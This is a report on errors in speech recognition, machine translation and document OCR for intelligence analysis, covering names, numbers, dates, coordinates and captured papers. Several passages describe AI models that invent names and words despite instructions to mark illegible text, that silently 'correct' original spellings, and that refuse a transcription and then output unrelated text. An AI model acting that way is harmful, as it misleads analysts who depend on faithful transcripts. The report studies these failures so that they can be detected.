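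Such a display would work best when the damage leaves a string that is not a word. In the Russian example, it leaves a real word, *ryady* ("rows"), which would count as a perfect match with an error rate of 0%. *Snaryady*, which has seven letters in Cyrillic, would have a rate of 3/7, or 43%, because three are missing, so an analyst who relied on the error rate would choose the wrong word. The analyst could notice the problem because "rows" makes no sense in the sentence, but only if the translator leaves it there.

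## Names, numbers, dates and coordinates

A wrong digit or name is rarely as obvious as "rows" was in the grain elevator message. "The trucks reach the bridge at 0400" reads as naturally as "at 0500", and the rest of the call may not show which is right.

### Why context gives little help

With names, context often favors the wrong answer, because a village is less probable than a better-known place, much as "marker" was less probable than "market". In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), Cochran, Dodson and Nore used two commercial systems to transcribe old cassette interviews from Skagway, Alaska. Without a list of local names, OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe captured 177 of 227 mentions of Skagway but none of the 11 mentions of Dyea, a nearby ghost town.

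Context may narrow a half-heard ordinary word to two or three likely candidates, but it doesn't make one digit more likely than another. After "grid four seven", the next digit could be any of ten. The recognizer must rely on the sound alone, and if the sound is poor, it will usually write a digit anyway.

These items are valuable for the same reason, because details such as a meeting place are hard to guess from the rest of the call.

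### Scoring names and numbers separately

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recognizer setups on 300 recordings of English workplace dictation. The recordings contained 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers, sums of money and addresses. The best system recovered 91.8% of the values, but it got every value right in only 68.7% of the recordings. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth for accuracy on these values.

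Recordings with more values were more likely to contain a wrong one. Across all the systems, accuracy per value was about the same in recordings with three values as in those with seven or eight, but the share of recordings with no wrong value fell from 63.5% to 41.4%. The speakers were reading scripts clearly, so intercepts should be harder. However, many of the failures involved web addresses and computer commands, which matter less in most phone calls.

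Real phone calls produced higher error rates for some items. *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to American health insurers. Software recorded the agent's name wrongly 10.8% of the time and the call's reference number 12.9% of the time. "Sabrina" became "Rina", and long numbers lost or gained a zero. Some of these errors may have occurred when the software extracted the name or number from the transcript.

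Names barely affect the word error rate because they are rare. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, names made up 183 of 10,776 English words. Deepgram's recognizer got 81.4% of the name words right and 91.1% of other words, a gap that added about 0.2 points to its word error rate. The other systems had smaller gaps that could be due to chance, but the test used one speaker and fairly easy names such as Maria.

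*CV-18 NER* (2026) reports error rates for a medium-sized Whisper model that had to transcribe Arabic speech and label items such as dates and places. The error rate for the first word of an item was 31.2% for dates, 42.3% for countries and cities, and 108.3% for other locations. These rates include labeling mistakes, and the last is based on only about 60 items.

A score designed for names can still miss invented ones. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) proposes

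named entity error rate = (S + D) / N

where S and D are the substituted and deleted words within names and similar items, and N is the number of such words in the reference. It leaves out insertions, which is sensible for its purpose of measuring whether a recording still reveals private details. But if a recognizer adds an uncle nobody mentioned, this error rate stays at zero. An intelligence service would also have to count names that appear only in the machine's transcript.

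### Names

A name from another script often has several English spellings. Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so the same four letters become Muhammad, Mohamed or Mohammed, and someone texting in Latin letters may write "m7md". A search for one spelling can miss the others. Transliteration can also make two people look like one, since *Ḥasan* and *Ḥassān* are different names but either may appear in English as "Hassan". Keeping the original-script spelling beside the English one lets an analyst search for both, though for speech the original-script spelling is also a guess by the speech recognizer.

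Many names are also ordinary words, and Arabic has no capital letters to mark them. A translator can turn a message that a man named Jihad is coming tomorrow into one about holy war, and the English won't show that the word could have been a name. Even in English, capitals don't reliably identify names. In the scripts for *Beyond Word Error Rate*, only 156 of the 327 words capitalized in mid-sentence were names.

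When a system replaces a name with a more famous one, the error is harder to notice because the result is a real name. A sergeant called Zelinsky might become Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that a version of Whisper did surprisingly well on people's names in spoken Wikipedia articles, and suggests that this was because Wikipedia favors celebrities. Such results are weak evidence of how well a system handles the names of platoon leaders or smugglers.

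### Numbers

People often group digits when they speak. In Srivastava and colleagues' recordings, Chicago police call beat 1412 "fourteen twelve", and in a longer number "twenty two" could mean 22 or 20 followed by 2. Arabic puts the units before the tens, so 25 is "five and twenty". If the recognizer misses the "and", it may write 520.

Other errors change the number itself. Even after an Nvidia model was fine-tuned on police radio, its ten most common confusions included writing "six" for "two", "eleven" for "seven" and "two" for "three".

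Speakers also correct themselves. A line in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) translates as "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." The paper's test checked which figure the software acted on, because a correct transcript contains both. A gist that keeps only the first figure gives the wrong price even when the transcript is correct.

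Translation adds errors of scale. Chinese has separate words for ten thousand and a hundred million, so a translator has to regroup large numbers. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on ten kinds of number. From Chinese into English, the models averaged 78.0% accuracy on large units and 98.6% on strings such as employee numbers. One model turned $350 billion into $35 billion. The best model got 98.9% of the large units right, and current models are probably better still.

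Punctuation can change a number, since 123.456 in German usually means 123,456 in English. A translation can also change the unit. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which 200 acres became 200 hectares in Danish, an area about two and a half times as large. A translation is safer if it keeps the original number and unit and puts any conversion beside them.

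Numerals in other scripts can mislead someone checking the text. The Arabic-script five (٥) looks like a Western zero, and the six (٦) like a seven. In typed messages, each digit has its own computer code, so simple software can convert the digits reliably. Scanned pages are harder because software has to recognize the digits by their shapes.

### Dates

The Iranian and Islamic calendars both count years from Muhammad's migration to Medina, but the Iranian year is solar and the Islamic year is lunar. The Iranian date 1405/7/15 is 7 October 2026. A translator that reads the 7 as July gives a date 12 weeks too early, and one that assumes the Islamic calendar gives a date in 1985.

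*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six language models on questions that combined date arithmetic with conversion between the Western calendar and five others, including these two. The models averaged 34.5% accuracy. They were less accurate when converting into the Western calendar, which an English report needs, than when converting out of it. When a language model wrote code that used a calendar tool, accuracy rose to 95.31%. Newer models may do better unaided, but there is little reason to rely on their unaided answers when ordinary software can do the calculation.

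Even a correct conversion of an Islamic date may be off by a day. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a question-answering system on Islam that uses fixed rules for Islamic dates but warns users that local moon sightings can shift the date. A report should therefore keep the original date next to the converted one.

The order of day and month causes trouble between Western languages too. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five small models on translation between English and German and accepted both British and American dates as correct. A reader who sees "3/7" still doesn't know whether it means 3 July or March 7. Writing the month as a word avoids the ambiguity.

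The meaning of relative dates depends on grammar and custom. Urdu *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and usually only the verb shows which, so a translation can misdate a meeting by two days if the recording cuts off the verb. In Arabic, "the night of Friday" traditionally means Thursday evening, because the day begins at sunset. A surveillance team relying on the literal translation "Friday night" would arrive a day late.

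A model that replaces "tomorrow" with a date needs the time and place of the call. If it uses the date of translation, or treats a timestamp from another time zone as local time, the date it gives will look precise but be wrong. It is better to leave "tomorrow" in the text and print the local date and time of the call above it.

### Coordinates

NATO's military grid divides most of the world into 100-kilometer squares. An eight-digit reference gives a position within one of these squares to the nearest 10 meters. The first four digits give the distance east of the square's western edge (the easting), and the last four give the distance north of its southern edge (the northing).

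Suppose a recognizer gets each digit right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all eight are right is

0.98⁸ ≈ 85%

so about one reference in seven contains an error. At 90% per digit, which seems possible on a poor radio link, the chance falls to 43%.

How much an error matters depends on where it falls. If the easting is 4712, an error of one in a single digit has these effects:

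| Digit | Easting becomes | Point moves |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5712 | 10 km |
| Second | 4812 | 1 km |
| Third | 4722 | 100 m |
| Fourth | 4713 | 10 m |

The northing works the same way. At 98% accuracy per digit, about 4% of references would have a wrong first digit in the easting or northing, which would usually put the point at least 10 kilometers off.

A missing number can do more damage than a wrong one. Suppose a soldier gives the position 4712 8365 as "forty-seven twelve, eighty-three sixty-five" and the recognizer drops "twelve". The remaining digits, 478365, form a valid six-digit reference, which gives positions to the nearest 100 meters. Software would split them into 478 and 365, and the point would move about 47 kilometers south. A single lost digit is easier to catch because seven digits can't be split evenly.

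Speakers who work in the same area often deliberately omit the letters that identify the 100-kilometer square in a grid reference, so software has to supply them. The wrong letters can move the point by 100 kilometers or more. Soviet-style military coordinates give the northing first, so software that assumes NATO's order will swap the northing and easting.

### Giving the recognizer a list of names

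One remedy for missed names is to give the recognizer a list of those likely to occur, which engineers call contextual biasing. The list, Z, becomes another input to the model's formula:

p(yₜ | y<ₜ, x, Z)

If Dyea is on the list, its probability rises, and weaker evidence in the audio is enough for the model to choose it.

Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared several designs. One added layers to Whisper's decoder that select the most relevant entry on the list, or none, at each step. Another added every entry to Whisper's vocabulary as an extra item, so the decoder could write a whole name at once. The speech language models received the list in their instructions. The table shows error rates, in percent, on rare words in English YouTube recordings.

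| System | No list | List of spoken words only | Same list plus 250 unspoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with extra layers | 48.1 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Whisper with extra vocabulary | 48.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8 | 24.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6 | 5.1 | 27.0 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2 | 4.2 | 27.9 |

The second Whisper design cut errors on these words by 88% when the list contained only what the speaker said. Nobody has such a list for a new intercept, so the last column is more realistic. The speech language models lost much of their gain in that column.

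The greater danger is a list that omits the name someone said. In a test on company earnings calls, Huber and Waibel gave the recognizers a list of 250 words, none of which was spoken. The rare-word error rate of Whisper with extra vocabulary rose from 18.7% without a list to 29.0% with this one. Most of the errors that unspoken entries added to this design were insertions of the listed words. If the list comes from a watch list, the invented name will belong to someone the service already suspects.

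Cochran and colleagues tested lists on real recordings, using instructions that contained a 34-entry vocabulary, the speakers' names and a short biography. With gpt-4o-transcribe, the number of listed terms captured rose by 75, out of 961 in the reference transcripts. Extra listed terms, beyond the number spoken, rose from 18 to 48, about two for every five gained. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extra terms fell from 83 to 72, but the model captured the place name Bennett twice instead of 12 times. The preregistered test, which compared typical recordings, found no increase in extra terms for either system, so the rise from 18 to 48 is a warning sign but not an established effect.

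Long lists can also make the rest of the transcript less accurate. In *LaSR* (2026), a 2,000-term list reduced errors on specialist terms from 20.4% to 16.2% but raised the overall word error rate from 6.25% to 9.33%. A 1,000-term list lowered both rates. *BaLEEN* (2026) reports that one method helped only when the list was limited to words in the recording.

Models still miss some names when given a list that includes them. In *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), researchers gave a model exactly the rare words in each recording, and it still repeatedly missed 94 of 1,360. The paper studies words whose spelling is a poor guide to their sound, as is true of many transliterated names. Lists also help little with numbers, as *OSynth* (2026) found with meeting transcripts, because nobody can list a coordinate in advance.

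A service could keep a short list of names for each unit or network it follows and transcribe important calls both with and without it. A name that appears only in the transcript made with the list is an unconfirmed lead for a linguist to check. *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to build this comparison into the recognizer, which weighs candidate transcripts made with the list against those made without it. The method also trains the model on lists that contain irrelevant words.

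### Checks that need no linguist

An analyst can catch some wrong coordinates by plotting them on a map. A truck park in a lake is probably an error, and so is a meeting point 300 kilometers from two people who plan to walk there. Plotting won't reveal an error of 10 or 100 meters, and in open farmland even a point that is a kilometer off may look reasonable. Place names need more care, because if the name of a village has been replaced with that of a famous town, the town will be on the map too. Software should flag an implausible point but not move it to the nearest plausible one, because the new location would be invented and the error would be harder to notice.

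Dates allow similar checks. If a caller says "Thursday, 7 October" about 2026, the weekday or the date is wrong, because that day is a Wednesday. This check misses one in seven random errors in the date, including any error of exactly a week. An Islamic date with a 31st day is also wrong, because no Islamic month has 31 days.

Repeated readings in the same call are stronger evidence. With 98% accuracy per digit, the software transcribes both readings of an eight-digit reference correctly 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72% of the time. Nearly all the other pairs would differ, and a linguist could listen to those. Even if the software always chose the same wrong replacement when it got a given digit wrong, only about one matching pair in 300 would be wrong.

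That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the errors in the two readings are independent. The system may mishear the same voice on the same bad line in the same way twice, or it may copy the first reading from carried-over text. The speaker can also cause a mismatch. In an air traffic example from *SCOPE* (2026), a controller gave flight 118 a heading of 330, and the pilot repeated "30" and called himself 1118. One automatic checker accepted this and rejected a different readback that was correct. Chung cites a study in which people detected readback errors with 95.6% accuracy and an automatic system with 59.9%. Software can put the two readings side by side, but a person should decide what a difference means.

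Agreement between two systems from different developers is another useful check, provided the comparison treats "seven" and "7" as equal. But both systems can wrongly output the same famous name, so their agreement on such a name is weak evidence that it is correct. Most systems do badly on some dialects, where almost every item would need checking. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, all 11 systems had word error rates above 30% on 14 of 20 clips of Emirati Arabic.

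Having a language model review each value can also give false confidence. In Qamar and colleagues' test, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 approved 99.85% of the correct agent names, but about 8% of the names it approved were wrong. Only 10.8% of the names it reviewed were wrong, so approving all of them would have been almost as reliable.

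## Reading captured documents by machine

Captured papers contain the same kinds of names, dates and grid references as intercepted calls, but software has to read them from an image. *VNCF NATO Document and Media Exploitation Course*, a course description from the C-IED Centre of Excellence, which works on countering homemade bombs, lists manuals, letters, diaries, notes, sketches and maps among the material. Someone photographs or scans each page. Layout software finds the blocks of writing and determines their order, a reading program converts each block into digital text, and a translator puts the text into English. An indexing program then stores the result with details such as author, place and date.

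Each step can change what the analyst finds. A photograph may cut off a margin, and layout software that reads across two columns produces sentences that nobody wrote. Indexing can also add content. Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, asked a vision-language model, which reads a page by generating its text, to fill in eight fields for each of 16 manuscript pages. Given a simple request, it filled every field on every page. Where it had no title or author, it used pieces of the main text. When the researchers told it to leave a field empty unless the page contained evidence, it gave an author for only two pages and a date for none.

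### What is public about exploitation units

A Department of Defense directive calls for units to exploit documents of immediate tactical value at the lowest practical level, with the National Media Exploitation Center as the central clearinghouse. Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has merged that center with its open-source intelligence center, partly so the two can invest in AI together. The agency's director for science and technology said the agency puts AI tools through a "quality assurance framework", but the article does not mention document reading.

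Suppliers describe the tools in more detail but disclose no more about their accuracy. SOSi's *Document & Media Exploitation*, a contractor's sales page, advertises human translators who work with machine translation and speech recognition on seized data. Straub, in *DCGS-MC All Source Hand Held Analytic Suite Prototype (POLAR)*, describes building a handheld prototype that read and translated French, Arabic and Chinese documents photographed in the field. No exploitation unit appears to have published an error rate, so the evidence on how such tools fail comes mostly from archives and libraries.

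### Two kinds of reader

Classical OCR programs, such as the free Tesseract, find the lines on a page and recognize the characters in them. On a bad page they tend to print nonsense or skip text. Vision-language models skip less text but add more that isn't on the page. On lines from historical Arabic manuscripts, Farazi and colleagues attributed 47.7% of Tesseract's errors to missing text and 0.1% to invented text. For the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, the shares were 11.9% and 15.9%. Invented text made up 62.4% of the errors from QARI-OCR, a model tuned for Arabic. The researchers counted text as invented only when the output was more than one and a half times as long as the correct text. An invented phrase that replaced a real one of similar length would count as a substitution, so the true shares of invented text are probably higher.

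Vision-language models can also change legible words. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues printed pages on which some words had scrambled letters, such as "sdanartd" for "standard", so a correct transcript had to keep the misspelling. Tesseract, another classical program called docTR, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word. olmOCR, a vision-language model made for documents, misread fewer than 5% of the scrambled words, but in 58.63% of those errors it restored the original. It therefore restored about 3% of the scrambled words, or roughly one per page.

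The risk is one word per page, but it is not spread evenly across words. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Call signs and code words are often short. Scrambling also raised Qwen3-VL's error rate on the untouched words on the page from 0.40% to 2.93%. A page full of unfamiliar code words could plausibly have a similar effect.

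The model may correct a garbled word to the wrong one. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR read "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", as "expected".

### Character error rate

Page reading is usually scored by character error rate (CER), which uses the same formula as word error rate but counts characters, including spaces and punctuation, instead of words. CER can hide invented text in the same way that word error rate can.

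Suppose a page has 2,000 characters. A classical program misreads 100 of them, for an error rate of 5%. A vision-language model misreads only 20 but adds a 40-character sentence, "The rest of the money is with Yusuf Ali." Its error rate is 60/2,000, or 3%, so it appears more accurate. Adding a 12-character name to a list would raise the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Replacing a real name with another of similar spelling raises it even less, because many of the letters match.

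### The files of a dictatorship

The closest public stand-in for a captured archive is probably a set of 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They are mostly typewritten reports by government agencies, often with handwritten notes, and come from poor black-and-white microfilm. Because the wider archive is sensitive, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (*When Low CER is Not Enough*, 2026) tested only models that could run on their own computers. An intelligence service would often have the same restriction. The table shows some of the models' character error rates.

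| Reader | Kind | Median page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning first | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya | Vision-language model for documents | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| docTR | Classical | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Classical | 11.86% | 20.92% |

On the median page, Qwen made less than a third as many errors as docTR, but its average was slightly worse because it failed badly on a few pages. A buyer who sees only the median could therefore prefer a different system from one who sees only the average.

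Neither figure shows the worst errors. In lists of names, the models added people who were not on the page, even where the print was clear. They also replaced people and countries with others that fitted the sentence, usually where the text was easy to read. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models whose output the researchers show wrote plausible words, although they had been instructed not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The words differed from model to model, which is good evidence that the models invented them rather than reading faint traces of ink.

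The models also corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and left others. This matters less, but a repeated misspelling can help to identify a writer, and correcting it inconsistently would hide the repetition.

Gardella and colleagues did not count how often each kind of invention occurred. Their examples show that invention occurs with recent models on realistic material, but a service would have to check its own pages to find out how often.

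### Arabic, Persian, Pashto and Russian

Arabic has the most published tests. *KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) assembled 8,809 samples of print, handwriting, tables and charts, and found that vision-language models had character error rates about 60% lower on average than classical programs. Farazi and colleagues later ran the benchmark's text-reading samples and seven other collections through Tesseract and small vision-language models. They also gave a vision-language model Tesseract's text along with the image. The table shows the character error rates in percent.

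| Material | Tesseract | Best vision-language model | Model with Tesseract's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, computer-made print | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Old printed books | 33.1 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| KITAB-Bench (mixed) | 40.2 | 38.7 | 32.7 |
| Modern handwriting | 67.3 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Manuscripts in Naskh, a common book script | 69.2 | 70.4 | 60.6 |
| Manuscripts in Maghribi, a North African script | 72.2 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
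| School essays (median) | 77.4 | 49.4 | 86.7 |

The KITAB-Bench figures look worse than they should because every method had an error rate above 394% on one of its 13 subsets. Even so, software generally reads clean print well, old print tolerably and handwriting badly. Tesseract's text helped the vision-language model when enough of it was recognizable to check against the image, and misled it when the errors were systematic, as with the Maghribi script. Tesseract's error rate alone was a poor predictor of whether its text would help, since the rate was slightly higher on the Naskh manuscripts, where the text helped, than on modern handwriting, where it did not.

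Larger commercial models do better on Arabic handwriting but still fall well short of experts. *ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on medieval scientific manuscripts and found character error rates between 16% and 22%, whereas two trained transcribers differed from each other in 2.6% of characters. On *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rates of the models tested, at 17.6% on print and 28.5% on handwriting. Google has since released newer models, which may have narrowed the gap.

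Training on similar pages can matter more than the type of reader. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared readers on lines from Arabic books printed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Kraken, a classical-style recognizer trained on such books, had a median character error rate of 3.1%, compared with 10.5% for the best of five vision-language models and 24.6% for Tesseract. A service that has captured a whole ministry's files might therefore do well to have linguists transcribe some pages and train a reader on them.

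The evidence is thinner for other languages. *PsOCR* (2025) tested 11 models on computer-made pages in Pashto with plain backgrounds and no handwriting. The best, a version of Gemini, got 89.9% of characters right but only 69.5% of words, even under these easiest conditions. *Persian Pixel* (2026) attributes slow progress in Persian mainly to small datasets that cover a handful of fonts. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) noted that few researchers had tested language models on historical Russian texts. Russian handwriting is particularly difficult because several letters, including и, ш, л and м, consist of similar short strokes, and a reader often has to work out from context where one letter ends.

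### Blurred and covered text

Two benchmarks test whether a model indicates when it cannot read something. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) includes questions about text that is too blurred to read or hidden from view, and the correct response is that the question cannot be answered as given. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses identity cards, receipts and prescriptions with parts blurred or covered. The model must copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognize, and leave a space for the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for doing this scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on accuracy without invented text.

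The result suggests that developers can train a model to leave gaps, which instructions alone failed to achieve on the Uruguayan pages. But the damage was artificial, and real stains and tears may be harder to judge. A space is also a poor way to mark a gap. If a stain covers two digits of a phone number, the analyst may mistake the space for ordinary formatting.

### The Xerox scanners

Plausible substitutions in documents predate language models. In July 2013 the German technology researcher David Kriesel noticed that a scanned building plan labeled a room as about 14 square meters, although it was clearly larger than the neighboring room, labeled as about 22. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, the original figure was 21.11 and the scan showed 14.13. The digits were sharp and neatly printed, and the scanner's OCR was switched off.

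*Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (Kriesel) traces the altered numbers to image compression. To save space, the scanner cut the page into small pieces, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one piece from each group to use in place of the others. If it grouped a 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, every copy of the page showed an 8 in both places. In a table of costs, 65 became 85, which somebody noticed only because the numbers were supposed to be in ascending order.

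Xerox first advised customers to use the factory settings, but Kriesel reproduced the error with those too. The company then confirmed an eight-year-old software bug and, later in August, began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. In March 2015 Germany's federal information security office banned the image format involved, JBIG2, for archiving. JBIG2 can store pages without loss, and Kriesel blames the way Xerox's software used it.

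The case shows the risk of treating a scan as the original in document exploitation. Even a perfect reader would transcribe the false 85 as it appears in the scan, and a second reader would agree. Services should keep the paper where they can, and otherwise keep an image that the camera or scanner saved without lossy compression.

### Tables, stamps, margins and crossings-out

Software can read every character in a table correctly and still put some of the entries in the wrong cells. If it skips an empty cell, the payments below may move up a row, so that each one appears beside the wrong name. Heakl and colleagues scored models separately on recovering table structure. GPT-4o scored 85.8 out of 100 on isolated tables but 60.6 on tables within whole documents, and Qwen2.5-VL fell from 59.3 to 11.7. The whole-document test used only 33 files and both models are old, but captured ledgers and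 rosters are more like the tables in that test than the isolated ones.

Many forms use long rows of dots to mark where to write, and Gardella and colleagues found that models often fell into repetition loops at these rows.

Stamps and marginal notes may hold the most useful information on a page, such as the date a unit received an order or an officer's approval. Layout software can discard them as clutter or insert them in the middle of a sentence. Published scores may not reflect these errors. El Jamiy and colleagues, for example, left library stamps, tables and separate marginal notes out of their transcriptions, so their error rates exclude those parts of the page.

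There seem to be no published error rates for crossed-out text. Software that drops it loses the writer's first version, and software that prints it as normal text can restore a name that somebody had removed from a list. A transcript needs to keep the words and mark them as crossed out.

Pages that mix scripts cause errors in both directions. All five vision-language models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested sometimes wrote Latin letters in Arabic lines, which the two classical programs never did. On the Uruguayan pages, Surya tended to read unclear Spanish words as English. Forbidding letters from other scripts is a risky remedy. On Arabic, it made little difference to four of the models but raised DeepSeek-OCR's median error rate by 79.2 percentage points. It would also remove any English that is actually on the page.

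Some mixed-script errors are invisible to the reader. The name of the Russian missile system С-300 begins with a Cyrillic letter that looks just like a Latin C but has a different computer code. If the software writes the Latin letter instead, a search in Russian may miss the document. Search software can avoid this by treating such look-alikes as the same letter.

### Choices for reading pages

Running two different text-recognition programs and comparing their output line by line is a promising check for printed and typed pages. If a vision-language model reads a sentence where a classical program such as Tesseract finds nothing, the line is worth checking against the image. Comparing two vision-language models can also help, since they often invent different words for the same patch of the page. Comparison with Tesseract is of little use for Arabic handwriting, because Tesseract makes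 so many errors there that almost every line would differ.

The readers should work separately, because their agreement is weak evidence if one has seen the other's text. Sharing text often improves accuracy, as the Arabic results show. But when Farazi and colleagues gave the vision-language model Tesseract's text from a different page, its character error rate on the Naskh manuscripts rose from 60.6% to 81.6%. Even with text from the correct page, the combined method made 44.2% of lines worse and 36.4% better, though it was more accurate overall because it did well on longer lines. Correcting the text without the image is riskier still, and made six of the seven readers less accurate on Arabic in Karamolegkou and colleagues' tests.

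An analyst who cannot read the script can still do some checking if each line of text is tied to its position on the page. If an English sentence is tied to a stain or a blank strip, or ten words of Arabic to a mark the size of a thumbnail, the analyst can tell that something is wrong. It is better to have separate software find the lines and pass them one at a time to the model that reads them. A vision-language model can write coordinates along with its text, but it generates those too, so they can be wrong in the same way. However, some models seem to read better when given the whole page than when given one line at a time.

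Counting lines and characters can also reveal errors. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro returned the wrong number of lines for nine handwritten court cases, which a program could detect without analyzing the Latin. In El Jamiy and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,037 characters for an 11-character line in which the scribe had stretched out a letter. That one line raised the error rate for a whole set of manuscripts from 18.9% to 74.3%. The researchers reversed the increase by removing the stretching marks before scoring, which makes sense for comparing models, but a service testing a product should look at the raw output.

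Some settings matter more than they appear to:

- **Output length.** With a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen2.5-VL cut off long pages of clean Arabic print and had an error rate of 36.3%. With a limit of 2,048, the rate was 3.8%. An analyst might not notice that the end of a page was missing.
- **Repetition.** The same model fell into loops on 28% of the school essays. Forbidding it to repeat any sequence of four tokens fixed 51 of the 56 failures, but the same rule could damage a roster in which every line ends with the name of the same unit.
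- **Image cleanup.** Sharpening reduced the model's errors on Arabic manuscripts slightly, while removing noise or converting the image to pure black and white increased them. Arabic uses small dots to tell letters apart, and cleanup can erase them.

Illegible text needs a visible mark that survives translation. The model does not reliably follow an instruction to insert one, so it would be safer for separate software to judge whether a line is readable and, if it isn't, insert the mark without sending the line to the model. The mark can also show what kind of text is missing. El Jamiy and colleagues' transcribers used different tags for unreadable words and unreadable numbers, which would let an analyst see that a line is missing a figure.

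A person should still read handwritten documents before anyone relies on them. In the tests on medieval court records, GPT 5.1 refused to transcribe the longer cases, and when asked for only the first few lines, it produced text unrelated to the manuscript. Gemini 3 Pro did well on some cases and failed completely on others. Its predecessor could not produce any reasonable transcription, so this advice may need revising within a few model generations. Until then, a service can use software to separate handwritten pages from printed ones and to make rough drafts for searching. Linguists should read the page before they see the draft, for the same reason that they should listen to a recording before reading its transcript.

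## Finding invented text without a reference

A service can't have linguists check every machine transcript and translation against the original recording or page. It needs software to pick out the ones most likely to contain invented text, so that linguists can check those.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector's recall is the share of inventions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean segments it flags. Precision is the share of flagged segments that contain an invention, and it depends heavily on how common inventions are.

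Suppose a service processes 100,000 segments, 1% of which contain an invention. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 inventions and 4,950 of the 99,000 clean segments. Linguists have to check 5,850 segments, of which only 900, or 15%, contain an invention, and 100 inventions get through. With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the share of segments with inventions, the general formula is

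precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The same detector would have a precision of 67% if 10% of the segments contained inventions, and 95% if 50% did. Researchers often test on collections with far more inventions than ordinary traffic, so a published precision is usually too high. Still, a linguist who checks the flagged segments finds an invention in about one in seven, compared with one in a hundred when checking at random.

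Two other scores are common in this research. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 26% for the detector above. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen invention a higher score than a randomly chosen clean segment. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

### The model's own confidence

Recognizers and translators assign a probability to everything they output, so the detector that needs the least computation flags text with low probabilities. A long word may consist of several pieces, each with its own probability. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a Russian system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports that either the lowest or the sum of the pieces' log probabilities identified doubtful words better than the average did. An average can hide one very low probability among several high ones.

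A model can still assign a high probability to a fluent invention, because the words it has already written make the next ones likely. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured this overconfidence by mixing 400 English sentences with noise. They first removed outputs that looked like obvious inventions. When the noise was between 3 and 63 times as powerful as the speech, 11.1% of a medium-sized Whisper model's output was wrong but had a probability above 0.7.

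Their remedy was a small program that lowers the probability of suspicious words. It cut the overconfident errors to 6.6% and made the probabilities more accurate on average, but it hardly helped to separate right words from wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs when choosing what to check. At the threshold where the share of wrong words accepted equals the share of right words rejected, that share fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

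Whisper's built-in scores are even worse at detecting invented text in transcripts of real speech. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on HALAS, the annotated earnings calls, in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. A classifier that used Whisper's average log probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability had an F1 of 23.6%.

Confidence appears to work better as a detector in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, which includes English telephone calls. For the speech language model Qwen2-Audio, a score based on average word probability caught 83% of the transcripts labeled as hallucinated, with a precision of 45%. But these labels came from automatic measures of word error rate and loss of meaning, so the 20.6% of transcripts labeled as hallucinated probably include many bad mishearings. The figures also imply that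 the detector flagged about 26% of the other transcripts. With the same detection and false alarm rates, its precision would drop to about 3% if only 1% of transcripts contained invented text.

### Running the input again, or through another model

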